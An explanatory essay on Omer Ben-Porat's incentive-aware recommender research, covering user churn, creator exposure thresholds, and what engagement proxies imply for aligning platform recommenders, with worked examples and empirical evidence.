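# Omer Ben-Porat's incentive-aware recommender research and what it implies for aligning platform AI

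## The problem of aligning a recommender, and Ben-Porat's approach to it

A recommender is a system that chooses which content each user of a platform sees, such as the next video on TikTok, the order of posts on Facebook, or the songs in a Spotify playlist. Creators are the people and firms that supply the content. Omer Ben-Porat, an assistant professor at the Technion in Israel, studies recommenders whose users can leave and whose creators need exposure and change what they make to get it. Most of this work is theory, but it bears on the practical question of how to run a recommender that serves users and creators over years, when the easiest thing to measure is what people clicked on today.

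### How a recommender ranks

A feed starts from data about the user. Digital Journal's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) lists past interactions and posts, along with details such as age, job, location and marital status. From these data, machine-learned models estimate how likely the user is to respond to each candidate post in each of several ways, for instance with a like, a reply or a repost. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products and puts the posts with the highest totals on top. In symbols, the score of item i for user u is

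score(u, i) = w₁·p₁(u, i) + w₂·p₂(u, i) + …

where p₁ is the predicted probability of the first kind of response and w₁ is its weight. Twitter published its version of this formula in 2023, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes as a first for a major social media platform.

The ranking depends heavily on the weights. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.30. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.45 and ranks higher, even if most of the replies are angry.

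Everything in the formula is engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, likes and watch time, and engagement is a proxy for what people care about. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, points out that a person may finish a video out of enjoyment, out of fear or to check whether it is true. Watch time alone cannot reliably separate the three. For the platform's owners, engagement represents attention they can sell to advertisers, but it is still a proxy for what they want. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* gives the example of a feature that cuts annoying notifications. Daily minutes dip at first, so a product team may drop the feature, although over some months it could have raised satisfaction and kept more users.

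### The alignment problem and Goodhart's law

Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon made an early case for treating recommendation as an alignment problem in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They argued that the most popular recommenders optimise metrics that are easy to measure and improve. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) defined the problem, starting from the value alignment problem in AI, which is to make a system's behaviour fit the values of whoever it acts for. Recommender alignment then means producing recommendations that serve the aims of the system's users, its builders and the wider society. Those groups can want different things, so the definition raises the question of how to trade off their aims.

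Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it as a target. Clickbait is an example on platforms. Early recommenders often showed people the items they were most likely to click on. Clicks are a fair sign of interest when headlines describe their articles accurately. But once a platform ranks articles by clicks, headlines that promise more than the article delivers take the top places, and writers have a reason to produce more of them. Yahoo and Facebook responded by measuring dwell time, the time a reader spends on a page before coming back, and Facebook later trained classifiers on examples of clickbait that people had labelled. Stray and colleagues worry that fixing one problem can cause another. For example, moving from clicks to time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

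Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of them, also worked on *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, which models the pattern mathematically. According to a summary that the AI company Imbue (2021) gave with a podcast interview, a system pursuing a proxy first raises the user's utility, then drives it below zero as it over-optimises. Letting the user revise the proxy brings the utility back up.

Evidence from real feeds supports part of the worry. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm picked for them. A team led by William Brady studied feeds on Bluesky, a smaller network, during the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. Northwestern University (2026) reports that engagement-based feeds amplified contentious content, while reverse-chronological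 feeds and feeds that diversified extreme content exposed users to less of it and still gave them a positive experience. However, the evidence that recommenders create "filter bubbles" is weak, according to Stray and colleagues. Stated preference looks like a better proxy than clicks, but it is still imperfect. In the Twitter study, ranking by what users said they preferred reduced angry and partisan content but possibly reinforced echo chambers.

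### The current case against short-term engagement

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* is the fullest recent statement of that case. A working group of sixteen researchers and practitioners, including Jonathan Stray, published it in March 2025. Its argument is largely about incentives inside companies. Platforms funded by advertising profit from immediate clicks and views, they reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, and investors reward the companies in turn. The group considers the choice between today's default feeds and purely chronological ones a false one, and it does not want to abolish personalisation.

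The proposed alternative is to optimise for long-term user value, which the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) ties to users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". The best evidence of these is what users say through controls and settings. Few people use those, so a platform may instead rely on the accounts users follow, on surveys, or on models that extend survey answers to everyone else. Engagement alone does not count as evidence. The Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a policy brief that applies the proposals to European law, recommends that platforms make long-term value the default for all users, even if this reduces short-term engagement.

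The brief also asks for holdout experiments of at least twelve months. In a holdout experiment, the company leaves some users' feeds unchanged while everyone else gets the new designs, so that a slow loss of satisfaction shows up in the comparison. The brief argues that having to publish the results would give companies a reason to avoid changes that make users worse off. But most platforms run no holdout longer than a business quarter, according to the institute's own follow-up. A small service may also not have enough users to spare. Holdouts can also raise ethical problems. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal TikTok review of a control group, about 10% of users, from whom the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 was in that group. Without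 an exemption for safety features, a mandatory holdout would also deny some users such protections.

Regulators moved in the same direction in 2026. On 6 November the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large platforms, because it can draw users into long runs of videos about sadness, self-harm or body image. Officials told journalists that this was the first time an EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. They want TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want and less on signals such as viewing time. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) quotes TikTok's reply that the Commission's statements are "fundamentally inaccurate". TikTok can still contest the evidence. The Commission's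 proposed KIDS Act would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

Platforms have begun to offer more explicit controls. In October 2026 Meta announced that Facebook users could describe their interests in their own words, though the company combines those instructions with its existing signals. Trattner asks what should happen when an instruction conflicts with what the user then does.

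### Ben-Porat's research

All these proposals concern what the score should measure. They focus less on how people react when a platform changes it, although those reactions can undo the change. The institute acknowledges one example in its brief, warning that simple chronological feeds can encourage spam-like behaviour, since whoever posts most often stays on top. Ben-Porat studies reactions of this kind.

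Ben-Porat took his doctorate at the Technion under the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz, and the two published *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* in 2018. It models creators who choose their content based on how it will be ranked. From 2020, Ben-Porat began publishing on creators and users who leave the platform. *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (2020), with Martin Mladenov, Craig Boutilier and others, models creators who need a minimum of exposure to stay. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (2022) models users who may leave when they are dissatisfied. *Learning with Exposure Constraints in Recommendation Systems* (2023) returns to creators who need exposure, but the system must also learn what users like.

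His recent papers add generative AI, which can answer a user directly and leave the creator without a visit. *Strategic Content Creation* (Ben-Porat, 2025), slides for an invited talk, sets out two models. In one, written with Gur Keinan, each creator i chooses a quality xᵢ and a sharing level sᵢ between 0 and 1, which fixes how much of the work the platform's AI may use. The AI's quality is Q = α(x₁s₁ + … + xₙsₙ), and a user goes to creator i with probability xᵢ / (x₁ + … + xₙ + Q). Sharing raises Q and so reduces the sharer's traffic. If the platform keeps all the AI revenue, nobody shares, so the AI has no content to use and earns nothing. If the platform instead pays creators a fraction ρ of that revenue, divided in proportion to xᵢsᵢ, then for a large enough ρ there is exactly one equilibrium with full sharing, in which everyone shares everything and no creator gains by deviating alone.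 The slides put the necessary fraction between 1% and 50% in standard settings, and it falls as the number of creators grows.

The other model, developed with Boaz Taitler, concerns an AI service that competes with question-and-answer forums. Users who get an answer from the AI stop posting on the forum, which was a source of the AI's training data. The service can therefore earn more later by not answering questions on some new topics. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that the revenue a service forgoes by always answering can be arbitrarily large relative to what it earns, and that in some instances the best selective strategy gives users close to twice the welfare they get when the service always answers. These are constructed worst cases, not estimates for any actual service. On his closing slide, Ben-Porat rates the work "TRL 1", the lowest step on a nine-step scale of technology readiness,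 and adds "Many limitations".

Ben-Porat does not appear to have commented publicly on AI alignment, so the link between his results and the recommender alignment problem is an inference. It is a small one, because both concern a system that does well on its metric while the people it serves do worse.

### Bandits, regret and the myopic policy

Several of the papers build on the multi-armed bandit, the standard model of an algorithm that learns by trying options. The algorithm has K options, called arms, and each arm i has an unknown average reward μᵢ. In each round it picks one arm and gets feedback only on that arm's reward. For a recommender, an arm can be a video, a genre or a creator, and the reward can be a click or a like.

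The difficulty is dividing the rounds between exploration (trying arms to learn about them) and exploitation (using the arm that looks best so far). For example, an algorithm might show two videos once each, one that 60% of viewers like and one that 50% like, and from then on always show the one with the higher average. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the first viewer of the better video dislikes it and the first viewer of the worse one likes it. The better video's average is then zero and the other's can never fall that low, so the algorithm never shows the better video again and loses about 1,000 likes over 10,000 rounds. If it had shown each video 500 times before choosing, it would have lost about 50 likes during exploration, and the chance of choosing the worse video would have been below one in a thousand.

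Regret measures this loss. It is the gap in total reward between an algorithm and the best policy that knows the facts in advance. In the plain bandit that policy shows the best arm every time, so if μ* is the highest average and aₜ is the arm picked in round t, the expected regret after T rounds is

Regret(T) = T·μ* − (the expected sum of μ(aₜ) over t = 1, …, T).

A good algorithm keeps regret growing more slowly than T, which means that the loss per round shrinks towards zero. (The word has nothing to do here with users who regret an evening of scrolling.)

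A myopic policy always shows the item with the best expected immediate result and ignores later effects. In the plain bandit problem, its only fault is that it explores too little. If it knew the true averages, it would be optimal, because the problem assumes that showing a video today doesn't change the videos or the audience tomorrow. Ben-Porat's models drop that assumption, so a myopic recommender can choose badly even if it knows everyone's tastes perfectly.

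### When recommendations change the platform

A recommender changes its own environment by driving people away and by leading creators to adapt. Users leave when they see too much that they dislike, and creators leave when they get too little exposure to carry on. Stray and colleagues, for example, describe Spotify as a two-sided market that has to satisfy both artists and listeners, or neither will stay. Creators also adapt by moving towards whatever the ranking rewards.

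In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) use a deliberately simple model to show what follows for the objective. Two of them had worked with Ben-Porat on the 2020 welfare paper or its predecessors. The model represents each user u and each creator's content c as a list of numbers, so that the product u·c gives the user's affinity for the content. If the set of creators is fixed and the recommender knows every affinity, it maximises total user utility by giving each user the creator with the highest u·c. Each choice is independent of the others, so the myopic policy is the right one.

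If the recommender could also decide where each creator sits in the space of possible content, it would have to pick the arrangement g of all creators that maximises users' average affinity for their best match under g. Moving one creator closer to some users takes that creator further from others, and whether the move raises the average depends on where every other creator is. In practice, no platform can place creators like this. They have their own skills, costs and interests, so the recommender can only influence them through the exposure and other rewards it offers.

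An ecosystem-level objective adds up utility over time, counting how today's recommendations change who stays on the platform and what creators make for it, whereas a myopic objective considers only today's users and content. Boutilier and colleagues wrote in 2023 that few, if any, large platforms optimise at the ecosystem level. They also acknowledge that their simple model equates a user's utility with affinity for a single matched item, although the value people get from a recommender builds up over a long course of use, and that it gives no weight to what creators get.

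## Choosing a measure of user welfare when dissatisfied users leave

Trying out an unpopular item loses a recommender one click in the basic bandit problem, but on a real platform it may lose the user. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) adds that risk to the bandit model. This gives a designer a reason to look beyond the next click, but it doesn't settle what the recommender should maximise over the longer visit.

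### Departing bandits

In the model, T users arrive one after another. Each belongs to one of several types, but the recommender cannot see which. At each step the recommender shows the current user an item from one of K categories. A user of type x clicks on an item from category a with probability P(a, x). A click earns the recommender one point, and the user stays for another item. After a non-click, the user leaves for good with probability Λ(a, x). Regret is now the difference between the best policy's total clicks over all T users and the recommender's total.

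If all users are of the same type, the best policy always shows one category, the one with the highest value of

P / (Λ · (1 − P)),

which is the expected number of clicks before the user leaves. This need not be the category that people click on most. Suppose users click on sports articles 60% of the time and leave whenever they don't click. They click on economics articles 50% of the time, but only half of the non-clicks drive them away. Sports yields 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 clicks per user and economics yields 0.5 / 0.25 = 2.

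The recommender has to learn these probabilities. The paper's algorithm keeps an optimistic estimate of each policy's value and gives each new user the policy with the highest estimate. Its regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors.

With two types, a click is also evidence about who the user is. If the recommender believes with probability b that the user is of type x, then after a click on category a it updates to

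b′ = b·P(a, x) / (b·P(a, x) + (1 − b)·P(a, y)).

Ben-Porat and his co-authors solve the case with two categories and users who leave at the first item they don't click. A user stays only while clicking every item, so a policy is a sequence of categories. They prove that at least one optimal sequence switches category at most once. This leaves few enough candidates for the same algorithm to again achieve regret of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor. They leave open how to learn with more categories, or with two types of user who sometimes stay after an item they don't click.

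Their example has these click probabilities:

| | Type x (40% of users) | Type y (60% of users) |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Category 2 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Always showing category 2 yields about 0.650 clicks per user, and always showing category 1 yields 0.633. The best policy shows category 2 for the first six iterations and category 1 from the seventh on. A user who reaches the seventh iteration has clicked six times in a row, which raises the probability that they are type x from 40% to about 44%. Category 1 is still less likely to get an immediate click (37.6% against 39.4%), but type x users stay longer with it, so switching yields slightly more clicks from then on (0.656 against 0.651).

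Fewer than four users in a thousand get that far, so the gain is tiny. Ben-Porat and colleagues put the advantage over always showing category 2 at just above 0.0000122 clicks per user, or about 12 clicks per million users. Their formula gives about 17 per million for a switch at the seventh item and 12 for a switch one item later. The difference matters in theory because a fixed loss per user adds up to regret that grows in proportion to T, but no platform would notice it in practice. The learning guarantee is also loose at this scale, since √T·ln T is about 13,800 clicks for a million users, before any constant factor.

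### What an average can hide

*Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) studies a recommender that has data on how common each type of user is and what each type likes, but cannot identify the current user, for instance because of privacy rules. The user likes or dislikes each item, and the first dislike ends the session. The paper defines a user's utility as the number of likes and social welfare as the average utility across users.

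In their example, half of the users are fans of category 1, which could be an unusual music genre. Fans like it with probability 0.95, and other users like it with probability 0.10. Category 2 is safer, since fans like it with probability 0.79 and other users with probability 0.81. The myopic policy always shows category 2 because a random user likes it 80% of the time, but the optimal policy always shows category 1.

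A user who likes each item with probability p gives p / (1 − p) likes on average before leaving. The paper gives the two averages, and the same formula shows how each group fares:

| Policy | Average likes | Fans | Other users | Users who leave after one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always category 2 (myopic) | 4.01 | 3.76 | 4.26 | 20% |
| Always category 1 (optimal) | 9.55 | 19 | 0.11 | 47.5% |

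The average more than doubles because the fans get five times as many likes. The other users lose almost all of theirs, and 90% of them leave after one item. Keinan and Ben-Porat also prove that the optimal policy can beat the myopic one by an arbitrarily large factor. In the instances they construct for the proof, half of the users never like the category that the better policy shows, so they leave immediately without liking anything.

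The example also shows that "retention" needs a definition. The myopic policy has retained more users after each of the first four items, and the optimal policy first retains more after the fifth. A designer who counts how many people stay for a few items would choose category 2, while one who counts total likes would choose category 1. A penalty on the worst-off user's loss would also favour category 2.

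Much of the damage comes from the assumption that one dislike ends the session, because the recommender never gets to correct its mistake. Suppose instead that only one dislike in ten drove a user away. A recommender could then show category 1 until the first dislike and category 2 after that. Compared with showing only category 2, this would raise the average number of likes from about 38 to 53 for fans and lower it from about 43 to 38 for the other users. The other users' loss is now small. So before a platform applies the result, it should find out how often a dislike makes its users leave.

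### Clicks and likes as utility

According to a footnote in the 2022 paper, the model stays the same if the reward is the user's own utility, measured by the number of clicks or articles read. This assumes that the user and the recommender have identical interests. Planning for retention corrects the recommender's short-sightedness, but it doesn't address the problem described by Goodhart's law, because clicks are still a proxy for welfare even when added up over a longer period. For example, this measure would assign very high welfare to a compulsive user who keeps clicking and never leaves.

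The formula p / (1 − p) makes this worse. Raising a user's chance of liking the next item from 0.80 to 0.84 adds about 1.3 likes, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 80. A recommender that maximises total likes therefore gains most from the people who are already least likely to stop. This follows from how both papers define utility, though neither discusses compulsive use.

Which policy is better for users depends on how welfare is defined. Suppose, in the same example, that a like for category 2 is worth 1 to the user and a like for category 1 is worth v. Always showing category 1 then yields 9.55v, which beats the myopic policy's 4.01 only if v is above about 0.42. If the fans enjoy category 1 in the moment but value it less than that on reflection, the myopic policy is better for users. The recommender would receive the same likes whatever the value of v, so it needs another source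 of information about v.

In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue more broadly that recommender research justifies its systems by the satisfaction of preferences but has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. In their view, it relies on economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. The criticism fits the two churn models, which treat a choice (the click) as a sign of satisfaction and then count it as welfare, without arguing for either step. It applies less to the mathematics, since a designer could let clicks determine how long users stay and measure each item's value to them separately, though the theorems would then need new proofs.

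*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models the gap between choice and welfare directly. The user's deliberate side ("system 2") decides whether to start on an item, and an impulsive side ("system 1") determines how long they continue. The algorithm maximises engagement time. Suppose a tempting video holds a user for ten minutes and a more rewarding one for four. If she always opens the tempting video, the algorithm has no reason to show her the other. To change that, she has to open tempting videos less than 40% of the time and give up whatever enjoyment the skipped ones would have brought.

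Shirali proves that trying to teach the recommender is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. The algorithm aligns everyone else with its own objective. Shirali also finds that even a signal that takes a little effort, such as clicking a button that does nothing else for the user, greatly reduces how far ahead a user has to look. In Ben-Porat's models, by contrast, users react with fixed probabilities and never try to teach the recommender anything, so they can object only by leaving.

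### Evidence on engagement, retention and stated preference

There is some evidence that long-run retention is a better target than short-run engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects results from a workshop with staff of seven large platforms. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking, mainly those against clickbait and pages full of adverts. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered and rose above that of a holdout group within three months. A short test would have favoured the worse feed both times, which is the kind of mistake Ben-Porat warns about in his models.

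However, the same workshop found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement itself increases retention, so a platform can't assume that people who keep coming back are content with what they see. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an audit of Twitter's ranking by Smitha Milli and colleagues, examined whether users wanted the tweets the algorithm chose for them. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 people and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

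Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political choices lower, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (0.24). Twitter's internal experiments had already shown that this ranking made people spend more time on the platform. So the audit is evidence against using time spent to measure welfare for political content, but it doesn't show that engagement is a poor measure for all content.

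The audit compared feeds at a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. Its re-ranking by stated preference drew on only about twenty tweets per person. The re-ranking reduced hostility almost entirely by showing readers fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced attacks on the other side too, without showing people more from their own side.

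More recent evidence suggests that some kinds of engagement are worse proxies than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 American users of X about their basic values and compared the answers with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but what the algorithm amplified among those posts correlated slightly negatively with their values (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

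The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to did not. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. People may be replying to argue, which would lead the algorithm to show them more posts to argue with. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested that explanation causally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. If the explanation is right, the like in Keinan and Ben-Porat's model is a better measure of user welfare than the mix of responses that X uses.

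### Surveys and delayed judgements

Platforms can find out what an item was worth to users by asking them. A survey shown at random also reaches users who rarely click, whereas most clicks often come from a small share of users. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes surveys in the video feed that ask how well a video matches the viewer's interests. Judged by the answers, only 48.3% of the matches identified by Meta's earlier rules for finding users' true interests were correct. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop already used surveys about individual items, although the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the use of surveys in recommendation "far from pervasive".

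Survey answers are scarce, and the models that predict everyone else's answers are imprecise. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, which means they explained around 4% of the variation. Answers also depend on wording, and people often answer "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" differently. When the question is whether something was "worth your time", nearly everyone picks 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, because that is an easy standard to meet. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms can also try out wordings until they find an innocuous question they can use to justify a more controversial change to the ranking.

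A survey can even bring back the original problem. In the paper *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answers to a model that predicted whether users would return the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Asking whether the video was worth their time didn't improve the prediction. In a 14-day experiment, ranking with the new signal reduced reports of bad content by about 1.4% and increased sessions per user by 0.03%.

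Those are improvements, but the researchers validated the question by how well it predicted retention. A compulsive user could truthfully answer "very likely" and be no better off for returning. Bakhshi and colleagues say their results do not establish any longer-run effect on users' value.

Asking later gives people time to reflect. Some platforms ask about the last session when the user next opens the app, and others survey overall satisfaction or well-being after months. Scores on the broader surveys rarely change. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after a major ranking change and found that their general well-being was no different from that of a group that had gone without the change for six months. Cunningham and colleagues warn that such results don't prove ranking has no effect, partly because these experiments miss changes in what publishers produce. But a measure that barely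 responds to a major redesign cannot guide everyday decisions. Session surveys may be a workable compromise, since one platform at the workshop recommended them as a link between questions about single items and questions about life in general.

Delayed surveys also miss the people who have left. In Keinan and Ben-Porat's example, half of the new users are not fans of category 1. If the recommender follows the optimal policy and surveys everyone remaining after the first item, non-fans make up less than 10% of those surveyed, so the results would look excellent. To hear from users who leave, the platform would have to survey a random sample at the first item or contact people after they have left.

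## Deciding which creators to keep viable

Creators can leave a platform too, and when one does, the users who liked that creator best have to settle for someone else. *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem. Ben-Porat co-wrote the paper, partly while he was an intern at Google. The platform in the paper aims only to maximize user welfare, but it still has to decide which creators to keep, because it can't recommend someone who has left.

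### A matching problem with exposure thresholds

In the model, each creator c has an exposure threshold ν(c), the minimum number of views or other interactions that the creator needs in each period. A creator who gets fewer leaves for good. Users send requests, and the recommender, which knows everyone's tastes and thresholds, sends each request to one creator. If n(q) is the number of requests of kind q in a period and π(q, c) is the share of them that go to creator c, the platform chooses π to

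maximise Σᵤ E[utility of user u under π]

subject to: π(q, c) > 0 only if Σ n(q′)·π(q′, c) ≥ ν(c), summing over all kinds of request q′.

The objective is to maximize total user welfare. The constraint only rules out plans that rely on a creator without sending that creator enough users, so the platform may let any creator leave. If traffic stays the same, repeating the same matching every period keeps the same creators on the platform, so the best plan for one period is also the best in the long run.

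A small example has six users and three creators, A, B and C, who each need two users per period to stay. The myopic policy sends three users to A, two to B and one to C, for a total utility of 10.2 (setting the example's free parameter to 0.1). C then leaves, C's only user gets nothing from B, and the total is 8.2 from then on. The best policy moves one user from A to B and one from B to C. Each moved user loses 0.2, all three creators stay, and the total is 9.8 in every period. In this kind of subsidy, the platform shows a creator to someone who would slightly prefer another one, so that the creator stays available. The choice of users to move matters, because sending one of A's users straight to C would also keep all three creators, but that user would lose 1.1 and the total would be 9.1.

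Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on all large instances. Mladenov and colleagues therefore solved an easier version that allows fractional decisions about whom to keep, and then rounded the answer. They simulated about 4,500 users and 50 creators, each of whom needed 80 users per period. Utility was the negative of the distance between a request and the creator's content, so its maximum was zero.

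| Topics | Policy | Average user welfare | Surviving creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly popular | Myopic | −2.41 | 43.8 |
| Evenly popular | Constrained matching | −1.23 | 48.0 |
| Skewed | Myopic | −5.68 | 34.4 |
| Skewed | Constrained matching | −3.40 | 42.0 |

In the skewed data, a few topics are popular and the others have small but loyal audiences. The myopic policy loses many of the niche creators. The constrained policy keeps about half of those, but still lets eight of the 50 creators leave.

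The constrained policy also did better when the researchers took users' tastes from real film ratings and Twitter follower data. They still simulated the departures, using a threshold they had chosen, so these results don't show that real creators behave this way. In another test, a recommender that picked creators at random, in proportion to how well they suited the user, did worse than the myopic policy. Adding some random variety therefore doesn't replace deciding which creators to support.

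### Which users pay for the subsidy

In the simulations, the constrained policy raised welfare overall but lowered it for some of the users who had been best off. Maximising the total can also put a large loss on one person. In a second example, creator A needs two users and creator B needs ten. Three users prefer A and nine prefer B, so B falls one short. Moving one of A's users to B raises welfare by 0.1 for each of the nine and lowers it by 0.8 for the moved user, so the total rises only from 5.4 to 5.5.

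Mladenov and colleagues offer a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty for the largest individual loss:

maximise total welfare − λ·MR,

where MR is the biggest gap between what any user gets and what that user would get from a policy designed for them alone. (The paper calls this gap the user's regret.) In the example, MR is 0.1 without the subsidy and 0.8 with it, so the platform should subsidise B only if λ is below 1/7. The mathematics can't say what λ should be. It depends on how much weight the platform gives to its worst-treated user.

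The experiments vary how quickly users tire of further recommendations, but not λ. Each user got four recommendations per period. When all four counted equally, the constrained policy raised average welfare from 48.6 to 63.6 and barely changed the largest loss (37.9 against 36.6). When each one counted a tenth as much as the one before, the policy raised average welfare from 13.5 to 18.0 and reduced the largest loss from 10.2 to 7.2. Subsidies reduce user welfare less in the second case because the platform can put the subsidized recommendations in slots that matter little to the user.

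### When the recommender has to learn what users like

Ben-Porat and Torkan (2023), in *Learning with Exposure Constraints in Recommendation Systems*, drop the assumption that the recommender knows users' tastes. Users arrive one at a time, and the recommender sees each user's type and shows them one creator. It knows the thresholds, but it must learn how much each type likes each creator and how common each type is.

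Three of their examples show when a subsidy is worthwhile even if users' tastes are known. Each has 100 rounds per period, two creators and two types of user. Type 1 users get a utility of 1 from creator 1 and 0 from creator 2, and type 2 users get the reverse.

In the first example, the types are equally common and each creator needs 40 views. Both get 50 on average, but in about 3.5% of periods fewer than 40 users of one type arrive. Without a subsidy, one of the creators is almost certain to leave within 200 periods. The platform only needs to subsidize a creator during those bad periods.

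In the second example, creator 1 needs 10 views and creator 2 needs 60. Creator 2's own audience supplies only about 50, so without a subsidy it soon leaves and the platform earns 0.5 per round. If the platform sends ten type 1 users to creator 2 in each period, those ten get nothing and the other 90 get 1, so the platform earns an average of 0.9 per round.

The third example keeps the thresholds but makes 90% of users type 1. Creator 2 now needs 50 views from people who get nothing out of them, so the subsidy yields 0.5 per round. Letting creator 2 go yields 0.9. In general, if a share p of users (up to 60%) prefers creator 2, the subsidy yields about 0.4 + p and letting go yields 1 − p. The two are equal at p = 0.3:

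| Share who prefer creator 2 | With subsidy | Without creator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A platform that maximises the average would therefore drop a creator whom 29% of its users depend on, leaving those users with nothing. Ben-Porat and Torkan don't include a penalty for individual losses like the one in the 2020 paper, though a designer could add one.

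Never subsidising creators and always keeping all of them can both cause regret to grow in proportion to T. A platform that never subsidises loses creator 2 in the second example and gives up about 0.4 per round from then on. A platform that always keeps everyone wastes views on useless creators. For example, if all users get 1 from one creator and 0 from another who needs 20 views in every 100, keeping both wastes a fifth of all views.

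### Explore first, then subsidise

Their algorithm, Explore, Exploit and Subsidize, works as follows:

1. For a number of rounds of order T^(2/3), it shows every creator often enough to meet the creator's threshold and to collect data. Nobody leaves during this stage.
2. It estimates from the data how common each type of user is and how much each type likes each creator.
3. For every possible set of creators, it calculates the best welfare per period if it shows only those creators and meets all their thresholds. It picks the best set.
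4. For the remaining rounds it serves users from that set, giving subsidies where the thresholds require them. The other creators leave.

With a million rounds and the thresholds of the second example, the first stage could take 25,000 rounds. In those rounds the algorithm ignores which type of user it is serving, so it earns about 0.5 per round instead of 0.9. It therefore loses about 10,000 of the roughly 900,000 points that the best policy earns.

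Committing to a fixed set of creators works nearly as well as an ideal policy. An ideal policy might use a creator for one last period before that creator stops being viable, but with k creators this can happen in at most k periods.

The exact version has regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, if periods are not too long. Exploring for N rounds adds regret of about N. The resulting estimates are off by about 1/√N, which can add regret of up to T/√N over the remaining rounds. The two amounts are equal when N is about T^(2/3).

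This is worse than the √T that Ben-Porat's algorithms achieve when only users leave, and Ben-Porat and Torkan prove that no algorithm can improve on T^(2/3) in general. Their proof uses two creators who serve the same minority of users, one very slightly better than the other. Each creator needs as many views as the whole minority supplies, so keeping both means sending users from the majority to a creator they don't like. If the recommender keeps both until it can tell which is better, it has to do this for about T^(2/3) rounds. If it drops one sooner, it has at least a one in four chance of dropping the better one, and it can't get that creator back.

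### Obstacles to deployment

The algorithm needs to know the thresholds. Ben-Porat and Torkan prove that regret grows in proportion to T for any algorithm that doesn't, and they say that the thresholds are unknown in most real-world cases. The platform discovers a threshold only by going below it, and by then the creator has left. It could add a safety margin, but in the second example, treating a threshold of 60 as 70 lowers welfare from 0.9 to 0.8.

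Even when the thresholds are known, they may add up to more than the views available. Some creators must then leave before the recommender has learned who is worth keeping, and regret can again grow in proportion to T. In the 2020 paper's film simulation, for example, 250 films needed ten views each per period, but only 1,000 views were available. The shortage didn't matter there because the recommender was given everyone's tastes in advance.

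Asking creators what they need would give them a reason to exaggerate. Ben-Porat and Torkan leave misreporting to future work, but their second example suggests how much it could harm users. Creator 2 needs 60 views. If creator 2 claimed to need 90 and the platform believed it, the platform's best response would still be to provide the 90 views, since this yields 0.6 per round, compared with 0.5 without creator 2. The false claim would reduce users' welfare by a third. Creators whose audiences have no alternative have the most power to exaggerate.

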